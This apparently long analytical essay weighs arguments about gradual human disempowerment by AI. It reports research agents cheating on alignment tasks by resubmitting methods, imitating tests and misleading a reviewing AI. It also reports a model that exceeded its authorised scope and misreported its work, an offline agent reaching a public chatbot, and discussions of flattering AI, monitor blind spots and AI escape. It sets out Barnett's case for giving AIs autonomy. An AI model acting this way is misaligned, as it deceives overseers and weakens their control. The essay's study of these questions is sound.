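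The AI in this scenario keeps 99% of what it produces, but unlike a power-seeking AI, it would not stop people from taking the resources back if they agreed to do so. The scenario therefore works only if they never agree. Davidson suggests several reasons why they might not. Hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to cooperate, and some of them hate one another. Their lives are not at risk, so they have less reason to make sacrifices. It might also be hard for one country's AI to check that another country's AI will keep a promise, because it would have to inspect the other AI's code and training data, and the other country might refuse for fear of spying.

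He also has to explain why millions of AI researchers would not solve the problem. He suggests that alignment might get harder as AIs become more intelligent and take on more complicated work. It might be especially hard to work out what a person would want after thinking carefully about a very complex choice. And as the AIs diverted more of the economy to their own ends, a smaller share would go towards fixing them.

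Davidson thinks this threat is coherent, but he is not convinced by it. He doubts that culture would change so much without the older generation dying off. He also expects fewer people to hold power than his scenario assumes, which would make it easier for them to agree.

He then asked whether the scenario could work even if researchers had fully solved alignment. It might if companies chose not to sell truthful AI. Customers may prefer to hear they are right, and governments may prefer an AI that justifies what they already do. A company that sold flattering AI might not want to admit it even internally, so its own managers would eventually have nothing better to consult. A few people might still have truthful AIs and invest well, but if they owned less than 1% of the world's wealth, they could not save much of the future. They could also lose a vote on how to use the rest.

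Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected. But he thinks AIs will have to be truthful wherever customers can check the answers, and that this truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. A company's employees would also want to know if they were about to lose control of their future, and the company could keep a truthful AI for its own use. One commenter objected that political leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available. Davidson replied that AI advisers might well fail to warn people that the future would be much worse than it could have been, but he found it less plausible that they would fail to warn people who were about to die. He therefore doubts absolute disempowerment more than relative disempowerment.

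### Whether AIs can fix alignment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a small part of the feedback loop that Davidson describes. Working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in other AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Several of the ten are faults one would expect from an AI that was only partly aligned.

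Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the existing research, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and test it on three to five public tests. The agents could build on one another's results, but they could not train the model to imitate a stronger AI. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

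They scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed. If a model went from 60% to 90% on a test, the method had closed 75% of the gap. A method had to improve the model's score on every test to get an overall score above zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had not known about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

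The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. These figures overstate the agents' lead, because Anthropic also says that Claude's best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

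Another of their experiments is more relevant to Davidson's argument, because it used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only a little of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit covering all ten failures. That figure may overstate how well the solution works, because Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its score on this same audit. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%, so even Anthropic's full training left more than a quarter of the gap open.

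These results support Davidson's claim that AIs could correct one another's faults quickly and cheaply, at least when people can measure the faults. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreak failures (cases where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training). But neither project ran the loop over several generations of AI, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and each attempt to fix those would take much longer than 30 minutes. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which specifies "well-characterized"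 failures, fits the evidence better.

A monitoring system found the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewing its proposal. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. This resembles Davidson's picture of AIs that want a good rating but have no larger plan, and as he predicted, people noticed the cheating. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but cautions that future models may not.

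The agents reduced sycophancy, among other faults, but this doesn't address the worry that companies would know how to make AIs truthful and would sell flattering ones anyway.

The more basic objection is that people can't measure everything they care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, argues that AIs doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean. Humans are unreliable at judging this, and AIs that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans don't catch.

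Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous AI 10% of the time. All three would miss it only once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but could miss it once in ten if they shared a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be more common when the researchers are copies of the same AI.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, Davidson's feedback loop could fail even without sabotage by the AIs, and people might not notice. This makes his first basin harder to reach. It gives less support to the claim that AIs would stay between his two basins, because the outcome they fear most is that people will trust and deploy an AI that is secretly pursuing its own goals. That could end in a takeover, as in Davidson's dilemma.

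### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work.

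None of the reported faults amounts to a plan to take power, so this is a real example of intermediate misalignment. The misalignment also came with a commercial benefit, which is the sort of trade-off Krueger expects. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than before at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to make an AI push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. A customer might well prefer an AI that finishes the job, at least until it does something the customer never agreed to.

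The case also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model at its launch earlier that month. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not stay within its limits reliably enough for OpenAI to release it. GPT-6 Astra's own perfect score was also only on OpenAI's test. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

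On the other hand, OpenAI noticed the problem and gave up a planned launch because of it, despite fierce competition. In Davidson's strongest version of the threat, companies gradually lose interest in finding such faults, but OpenAI had not lost interest. One faulty version also doesn't show that partial misalignment lasts. To show that, we would need to see the same kinds of fault survive several generations of AI while companies seriously tried to remove them, or while competition stopped them from trying.

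Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. The release does not prove that the company fixed the underlying problem. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident, in which an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Bloomberg says the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. That limits the damage a partly aligned AI can do during training, but it doesn't make the AI better aligned.

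## The case that slow adoption and resistance make it improbable

Davidson doubts gradual disempowerment because of how he expects AIs to behave, but other critics have doubts based on what they expect people to do. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people may well fight back before they have lost their influence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think firms and governments will take decades to reorganise around AI, and that people can stay in charge of it when that happens.

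### What Jedlička thinks the forecast leaves out

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička examines the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Both describe feedback loops, in which the effects of a change strengthen or weaken it. He objects that every loop they describe makes the danger worse. A loop could also reduce the danger. For example, if a bank replaced its clerks with AI, the clerks and their families might vote for a party that taxes such replacements, and other banks might then keep their clerks. Without such loops, he argues, the forecasts leave out conflict, organised opposition and changes of mind, and treat society as a passive recipient of technology.

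He traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies have to adapt. He prefers a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Part of this charge is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts by voters and regulators to correct the problem, and argue that these will weaken. Jedlička himself notes that they expect an AI-equipped security force to hold off a revolution. But that doesn't explain why people would stay quiet in the years before such a force exists, while the state still needs human police and soldiers.

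### How people could change the course

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who think a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He thinks that if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, the blame will matter more than whether AI caused them. Beliefs can also give people a reason to organise. Marx described a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his followers used that description to build movements that changed the society he had described.

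Once some people have organised, others organise against them. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in protest at power looms, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce opposing camps too, and imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He thinks today's opponents may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, because many threatened workers are highly skilled professionals. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike to demand rules on AI.

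Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence or lock-in. Britain's railway companies fought a "gauge war" over the distance between the rails until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička thinks early choices about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models or keep them on their own servers, will have similar effects.

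Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions have different histories. The European Union has long protected workers and regulated markets, which may help it absorb job losses. China's Communist Party can restrict both AI and public debate about it, while the US government leaves more to the companies. Kulveit and colleagues forecast a worldwide, permanent loss of human influence, but Jedlička thinks regions are more likely to diverge.

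He relies more on experiments and theory than on history for his psychological mechanisms. He cites a study in which Nozawa and colleagues gave children robots at home that couldn't speak. Within days, the children had formed strong bonds with the robots and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up attached to AI might defend it. Others might feel that AI was limiting their freedom and fight to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance.

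Some of these mechanisms could make gradual disempowerment more likely. Lock-in is a reason to expect that a ministry will never rehire the staff who knew how to run it without AI. Children who love their robots may grow up to vote for giving robots more power. The historical cases are also better evidence that people fight over new technology than that they stop it. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also thinks the printing press helped spread the Reformation and may have contributed to the Thirty Years' War, but neither the Reformation nor the war stopped printing.

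### An upheaval that comes before the technology

Many writers use "singularity" for a point at which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and transforms society. Jedlička distinguishes a technological singularity, the leap in AI capability, from a social singularity, an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect the leap, whether or not it happens.

Suppose that most workers in a country come to believe that AI will make them unnecessary within five years. They strike, occupy data centres and bring down the government, and the next government bans the training of larger models. AI has not yet replaced many of them, but because they acted on the forecast, it may never come true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a response strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so an ordinary protest or a regulatory delay would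 not count.

He does not predict that this will end well. A government might crush the revolt, which could strengthen the existing order for decades. Revolutionaries might turn on AI companies and researchers, or a counterrevolution might turn on the people trying to restrain them. Or everyone might ignore the warnings, and the technological leap might follow anyway.

Even if Jedlička is right that the gradual path is unlikely, most people could still end up as powerless as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a president used automated police to crush the strikers and stay in office, that would be power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment, but the strikers would still lose their influence, and sooner.

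He gives no probabilities and says such upheavals are notoriously hard to foresee. He allows that events could follow the gradual disempowerment forecast for a long time before unrest broke out. This matters because people who revolt late may no longer have the means to win. He also warns against assuming that societies will cope with AI because they coped with earlier technologies, since none of those could outthink people.

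### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They don't use "normal" to mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the changes people have to make before the products are worth much. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power gained little at first. The gains took nearly forty years to show up because owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

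Mistakes slow adoption further. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep adoption slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

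Their figures on use date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan gave newer evidence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an AI succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything it does.

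Narayanan expects people to move into this kind of checking and directing. He divides software development into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. AI has sped up the coding, but he thinks that was only about a third of the work. He says that when ships got engines, sailors stopped rowing and took on specialised jobs in steering and navigation. He also points out that more radiologists are employed now than a decade ago, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would be close to extinct within five years. His claim that translators' employment has stayed roughly stable is less convincing, because the 2025 essay named them among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

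The essay also argues that people would still have work once AI can do every job that exists today. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks machines can't yet do, including some nobody has thought of. This argument holds only if such tasks never run out. In Korinek and Suh's simplified model, they do run out, and wages collapse.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without approving everything it does. They don't want to require such approval because they think the approver would usually become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor, which is close to what Mowshowitz predicts. An electricity company, for example, could instead let AI balance supply and demand across its network while limiting which switches it can reach, auditing its decisions every month, and fitting a circuit breaker that stops it in an emergency. They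 expect companies to want such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

Narayanan agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on more than one might expect. In the keynote he called a future in which AIs own and run companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AIs are aligned. He also warned that people who let AI agents do their work without understanding how the agents do it will gradually give up control. But he thinks people can prevent this future through policy and politics, so his optimism is a call to action as well as a forecast.

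He was still making the case in October 2026, on an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* called "Intelligence Isn't Power". The title matches a distinction in the 2025 essay, where he and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on how much power an AI has to change the world rather than on its intelligence alone. They want to stop capable AIs from gaining that power, whereas many safety researchers assume that AIs will have it and try to align them.

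Narayanan applies this view "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for instance because AI starts rapidly improving itself. He doubts that even such a break would put everyone out of work quickly, since a superintelligent AI with a new cancer drug would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. The essay excludes military AI, so it doesn't address Duvenaud's argument that states will stop needing soldiers. It also makes no predictions beyond the next few decades.

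That last gap matters most. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose influence slowly, and the worst part of Duvenaud's story comes after the machine economy has doubled many times. Slow adoption gives people more time to prevent this loss of influence, but doesn't prevent it by itself.

### Whether people can afford to hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that competition can reward caution. Waymo, known for its careful approach, had the best safety record of the four companies they compare and was the most successful. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

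But a car crash has a victim, a date and a company to blame. When a firm lets AI choose its strategy, no customer gets hurt and nobody complains to a regulator. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the harm falls on the whole public over many years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies often push the costs of poor safety onto other people, but reply that regulators can make the companies pay. They give meatpacking, steamboats and aviation as examples, and describe social media as an exception. It is less clear how a regulator would charge a company for its share of a society's lost influence.

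Even people who would like to slow AI development may feel unable to. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that slowing AI to give people more time to adjust would probably be good, if there were an elegant way to do it. But without a coordinated global slowdown, he wrote, companies were developing the technology "at breakneck speed".

People may also become less able to resist as AI spreads. As with the baristas in the coffee example, a strike by skilled professionals works only while somebody needs their skills, so the advantage Jedlička describes may not last. People therefore have the most power to resist early, when AI has done them little harm, and less by the time they have the strongest reasons to resist. Jedlička's social singularity might avoid this problem, because people who act on the harm they expect don't have to wait for it to happen.

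### What people did in 2026

Software developers have not taken decades to change how they work. Cal Newport, who writes about technology and work, informally surveyed more than 300 of them in the winter of 2025–26, and most said they had switched from writing their own code to instructing AI agents. The change was even faster at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted.

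Narayanan and Kapoor can accept both figures. They predict that people will direct AI, as Newport's developers did, and the amount a researcher spends on agents doesn't show who makes the decisions. OpenAI also makes the agents its staff use, so it isn't a typical employer. But the speed of adoption casts doubt on the assumption that people will always have decades to adapt.

Narayanan's team also tested whether agents could do AI research. It gave them a budget of a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers had solved in work not yet published, so that those researchers could judge the results. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though they had only two case studies. If that changes, Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI could start to matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff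 went from writing all their own code to having agents write and edit entire files. It warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

Opposition to AI is growing, at least in opinion polls. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* cites Gallup figures in which 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Jedlička says the gradual forecasts leave out this sort of change of mind. But people can dislike a technology and still use it, and a poll doesn't show whether they will organise against it.

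Employees of AI companies also spoke out in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers still need them, so they have more bargaining power than outside protesters. But they use little of that power by signing a letter unless they are prepared to stop working, and they will have less of it if AI agents take over more of their work.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, which shows that a leading company can hold back despite competition. OpenAI acted because of problems with its own models, though, and it soon released a successor. A company may well stop for a fault it can detect and hopes to fix, but that is weak evidence that it would stop selling a model that worked perfectly and left customers with less influence.

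The Contrarian reported in late 2026 that the incoming US Congress was eager to legislate on AI, but Senator Ruben Gallego said that Congress could not match the speed of the technology, and Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier. AI companies are also trying to influence the rules. In October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that someone had leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which he described as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this lobbying, but the leak doesn't show that it will succeed.

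In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set out the drawbacks of extraordinary measures and argue instead for ordinary policies that make society more resilient. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. This weakens their case, because it depends on governments doing work that most have put off.

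The article in The Contrarian adds a reason politicians might keep putting it off. Its author works at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, and thinks supporters of regulation do harm when they describe AI as unstoppable. This resembles Jedlička's bank run, because if enough voters believe nobody can control AI, they will stop asking their representatives to try.

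## The case that peaceful disempowerment could be good

Matthew Barnett accepts much of the forecast that Jedlička and Narayanan dispute. He thinks AIs may well end up with most of the world's wealth and influence, and that this could be good if it happened peacefully. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he objects that writers on AI risk usually equate preventing human disempowerment with securing a good future.

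His argument has four premises:

1. A group can lose relative power without its members becoming worse off.
2. Law and trade can protect people even if AIs are collectively much stronger.
3. AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake.
4. From an impartial point of view, humans have no special claim to rule.

Barnett thinks an impartial observer could welcome peaceful disempowerment if people stay safe and prosperous while AIs with interests of their own also flourish. He calls this credible but not certain.

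### Peaceful and violent disempowerment

Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment as a fall in humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making, perhaps to a very low level, without major violence or catastrophe. People and AIs continue to live together and trade. His definition excludes futures in which AIs later turn on people, take away all their rights, steal their wealth, or heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive. In violent disempowerment, AIs take power by force.

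Peaceful disempowerment is easy to accept as tolerable because its definition excludes the worst outcomes, but it is harder to know whether a transition that began peacefully would stay peaceful.

In a 2023 comment, Barnett described a similar future much more darkly. In his "modal tale of AI doom", the version he thought most likely, AIs and robots go from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hand over the real power, keeping only their titles. At first almost all the AIs are happy to work for them, but the AIs' values drift, and eventually they decide to stop listening. The story ends in human disempowerment or extinction. Barnett called this somewhat likely and "very bad", even though it involved near-perfect alignment and no deception. He didn't put its probability above 50%, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the problem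 and help them avoid it.

When a critic quoted the comment to him in 2025, Barnett said his views had changed, but less than the critic inferred. He still largely agreed with the comment but thought he had worded it poorly, because he had not distinguished violent from peaceful disempowerment. He objected on moral grounds mainly to AIs seizing power suddenly by unlawful or violent means. If people willingly transferred power through legal and economic processes, he thought the result would probably be good, or at least neutral.

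This explanation only partly fits the original story. The people in it hand over power voluntarily, which sounds peaceful, but the AIs are supposed to obey them and later decide not to. The same handover could therefore be either kind of disempowerment, and people might not find out which until it was too late to act.

### The English aristocracy

Barnett took his main historical example from a less optimistic post, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, in which a blogger called Beren answers people who think humans will stay in charge because they will own the AI economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned almost all the capital and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from them. But within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without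 violence. Beren thinks this was partly because the best returns came from new kinds of capital and new firms. A manufacturer could start with a small loan and one factory, and reinvest the profits until he was richer than the local landowner.

Barnett accepts this history but points out that many individual aristocrats invested in industry and did well. Some who didn't invest still kept or improved their standard of living, because most industrial wealth was new and hadn't come at their expense. Most people now think the change was good, since everyone else gained too.

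Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. In his interview with Wiblin, he says the English aristocrats had land and political connections, and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet missed out on most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while their society became much richer.

Barnett and Duvenaud therefore agree that the aristocrats lost relative power but disagree about whether the aristocrats became poorer, and neither gives figures. Commenters on Beren's post also disagreed about this. One thought that the heirs of the European nobility were still very rich on average. Another replied that this overlooked how many noble families there had once been. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the 18th century, and few of their descendants live off land today. A third listed rulers who had lost everything, including the French royal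 family and the Qing dynasty. Settling the question would require statistics on what happened to the typical aristocrat, which another commenter asked for.

The history supports Barnett's first premise as he states it. It shows that a ruling group can lose its dominance while many of its members stay comfortable, but not that this usually happens.

The aristocrats also had advantages that people in an AI economy might lack. The industrialists who overtook them were human, so they needed the same food and climate. And a ruined landowner could look for a job, but there might be no jobs for humans in an AI economy.

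Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Barnett's post, raised a different problem with the comparison. Commoners caught up with the aristocrats by earning wages, but AIs might never earn much. Developers could copy AIs until their wages barely covered their running costs, and most customers would rather use an AI that served them than pay one with its own goals. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more while they were still scarce, or if regulation made it expensive to create new ones. He added that freed slaves had gained some independence through paid work, although most started with almost nothing. If Finnveden is right, Barnett's future is less likely, though it would be just as good if it happened.

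### Whether law would bind much stronger AIs

In the comments on the forum post by Kulveit and colleagues, Ian Turner pressed Barnett on the second premise, asking what people could offer in trade if AIs did almost everything better. Barnett replied that humans in general could live on property such as land, businesses and shares, as retired people live comfortably without working because they have savings, investments and state benefits.

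Turner also doubted that "lawfully" would mean much once people had lost influence over the law and the use of force. Barnett replied, much as Cowen had argued, that any one person is already helpless against everyone else, and that laws keep her safe.

Turner was not convinced, and Barnett did not reply to his objections. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have established a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He added that people could rely on trade only if their investments did as well as the AIs'.

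People have reasons to protect retirees by law, since retirees vote and most workers expect to retire one day. Humans never had a comparable reason to respect a chimpanzee's territory. AIs might likewise need laws against stealing from one another but not against stealing from people.

But laws also protect some people who can't bargain or fight back, such as newborn babies, because stronger people care about them. Barnett can hope that AIs will care about humans. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicted that even unaligned AIs would share many human moral ideas, because their developers would train them on human data. They might then keep respecting people's property after they were strong enough to take it. This is probably his best answer to Turner, but it makes people's safety depend on what AIs value, which is why alignment researchers want to influence those values.

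In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett gave another reason to think AIs would cooperate. He argued that an AI that wants independence has a motive to deceive people or escape from its developer, but would have less to gain from either if it could own property and pursue its goals legally. This argument works well for an AI that would lose a fight, but it is less reassuring about AIs that already run the police and the army, because they could break the agreement without much risk.

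### When AIs buy the farmland

One commenter put a harder case to Barnett, in which AIs break no laws and use no violence, but over months or years they buy up farmland and use it for something else, until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. The commenter suggested that this might count as an indirect form of violence.

Barnett agreed that it would be bad if a large share of humanity became destitute and died, whether AIs or humans caused it. But he thought this was unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. He expected people to live on dividends, interest, asset sales, welfare, charity and help from their families. Some might also work in jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. The commenter replied that society should not aim for a future in which more than 90% of people need welfare or charity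 to survive, and that customers' preference for humans would sustain very few jobs.

Barnett concedes in his answer that a lawful transfer of resources could still be a disaster, which exposes a gap in his argument from trade. Suppose an AI company offers a farmer ten times what he could ever earn from growing wheat. He sells, and his neighbours then pay slightly more for bread. If thousands of farmers do the same, people who own no land may go hungry, even though every sale was voluntary and benefited both buyer and seller.

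A government could prevent this by reserving some farmland or guaranteeing everyone food, which a very rich economy could easily afford. But somebody would have to make the government do it. People's standard of living might therefore depend on the political influence that Barnett thinks they can safely lose.

### Whether AIs have an equal claim

Even if people came to no harm, the change would be good only if somebody gained from it, and Barnett thinks AIs could. He argues that a being's claim to freedom depends on what kind of mind it has, not on whether that mind is biological. Parents let a child grow up, gain legal freedoms and perhaps become powerful, and he sees no reason to treat an AI with similar mental capacities differently.

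He gives two reasons to expect that advanced AIs will be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests it does something useful and could arise in machines that behave similarly. And an AI that acts independently in the world needs perception and long-term planning, which he thinks may be enough for morally important kinds of consciousness.

Barnett also leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. On this view, an AI's preferences could count even if it couldn't feel pleasure or pain. Guillaume Corlouer objected in the comments that preferences might not matter in themselves without consciousness, and that nobody has a working theory of consciousness to check whether an AI is conscious. Handing the future to AIs that felt nothing might benefit no one.

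Barnett imagines parents who have genetically engineered their children to serve them. If a child develops a wish of her own, even a harmless one like collecting paperclips, the parents have her brainwashed. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks much alignment research treats AIs similarly.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with comparing AIs to children. Developers have a lot of control over what their AIs want. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal rights, the commenter wrote, Anthropic could ask it to sign them away, and it would. A parent can't choose what a child will want at thirty, or make a million copies of her. A company that could do both might create a huge population of AIs that voted as the company wished. Respecting the AIs' preferences would then give more power to the company's owners.

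Barnett does recommend caution. He thinks that people should extend freedoms to AIs gradually, because nobody has much experience of how AIs behave, and that AIs should be subject to laws just as humans are.

Barnett's fourth premise is more radical. In February 2024 he asked why effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, were not more interested in speeding up AI. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and have no reason to care whether humans or AIs enjoy it, so they might prefer an enormous population of AIs to a small population of prosperous humans. Barnett answered those who expect humans to be kinder rulers than AIs by pointing out that humans are responsible for factory farming.

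Emre Kaplan answered that the change would probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about AI. He thought that increasing the chance of a utopia by 2% would matter far more than getting there ten years sooner. Barnett said that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter was willing to accept that delay if people could have used the extra time to learn something useful. Nobody knew at the time that industrialisation would go well overall. Kaplan's argument seems stronger than Barnett's reply, because someone can be impartial between humans and AIs and still want to avoid an irreversible mistake.

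Impartiality could also threaten the people Barnett expects the law to protect. Duvenaud imagines a society turning against a few humans for keeping an acre to themselves, and a strict total utilitarian might side with that society. Barnett prefers rules that let some people gain a lot without making anyone else significantly worse off. Such rules would let the humans keep their land, but he would need to persuade the AIs to share this preference.

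Barnett isn't entirely impartial either. In April 2024 he wrote that morality is "arbitrary" and that he chooses to give substantial weight to people who are alive now. That is one reason he wants faster medical progress. A critic could also choose to give weight to people's control over their own future, and Barnett could hardly object that this choice was arbitrary.

Duvenaud thinks people don't have to settle these questions in advance. If they stay in control and later decide that a civilisation of AIs would be wonderful, they can create one. He thinks it very unlikely that people would lose power by accident and happen to get a future they would have chosen. Wiblin suggested that some things might be valuable whatever people think of them, and that machines might achieve them after people had lost control. Duvenaud called this a "weird corner case".

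### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson also thinks it could be good for people to give up decisions, but for a different reason. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he criticises the original paper for assuming that handoff, in which people deliberately pass decisions to AI systems, is bad. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AIs might be better in all these respects. If so, he says, human decision-makers would be like a ten-year-old making big decisions, and refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake".

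Barnett is willing to let AIs pursue their own goals, whereas Davidson is talking about AIs that pursue people's goals better than people can. Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply, and the leaks and shortages stop. The residents make fewer decisions but get more of what they want, which is why Davidson thinks handoff could increase people's effective control.

If the residents can take the job back whenever they like, this isn't gradual disempowerment, which requires an effectively irreversible loss of influence. The case is harder if they can't, perhaps because nobody remembers how to run the system. Davidson wants strong evidence of deep alignment before people let AIs replace them. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that researchers could easily misjudge an AI's safety, people might wrongly think they have that evidence.

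### Living without being useful

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, argues that people could welcome becoming obsolete. He defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, and notes that it always depends on some goal or standard. The "human computers" who once did calculations for scientists and armies became obsolete because machines got so much better at arithmetic that nobody had a reason to employ people for it, even though the people were as good at it as before.

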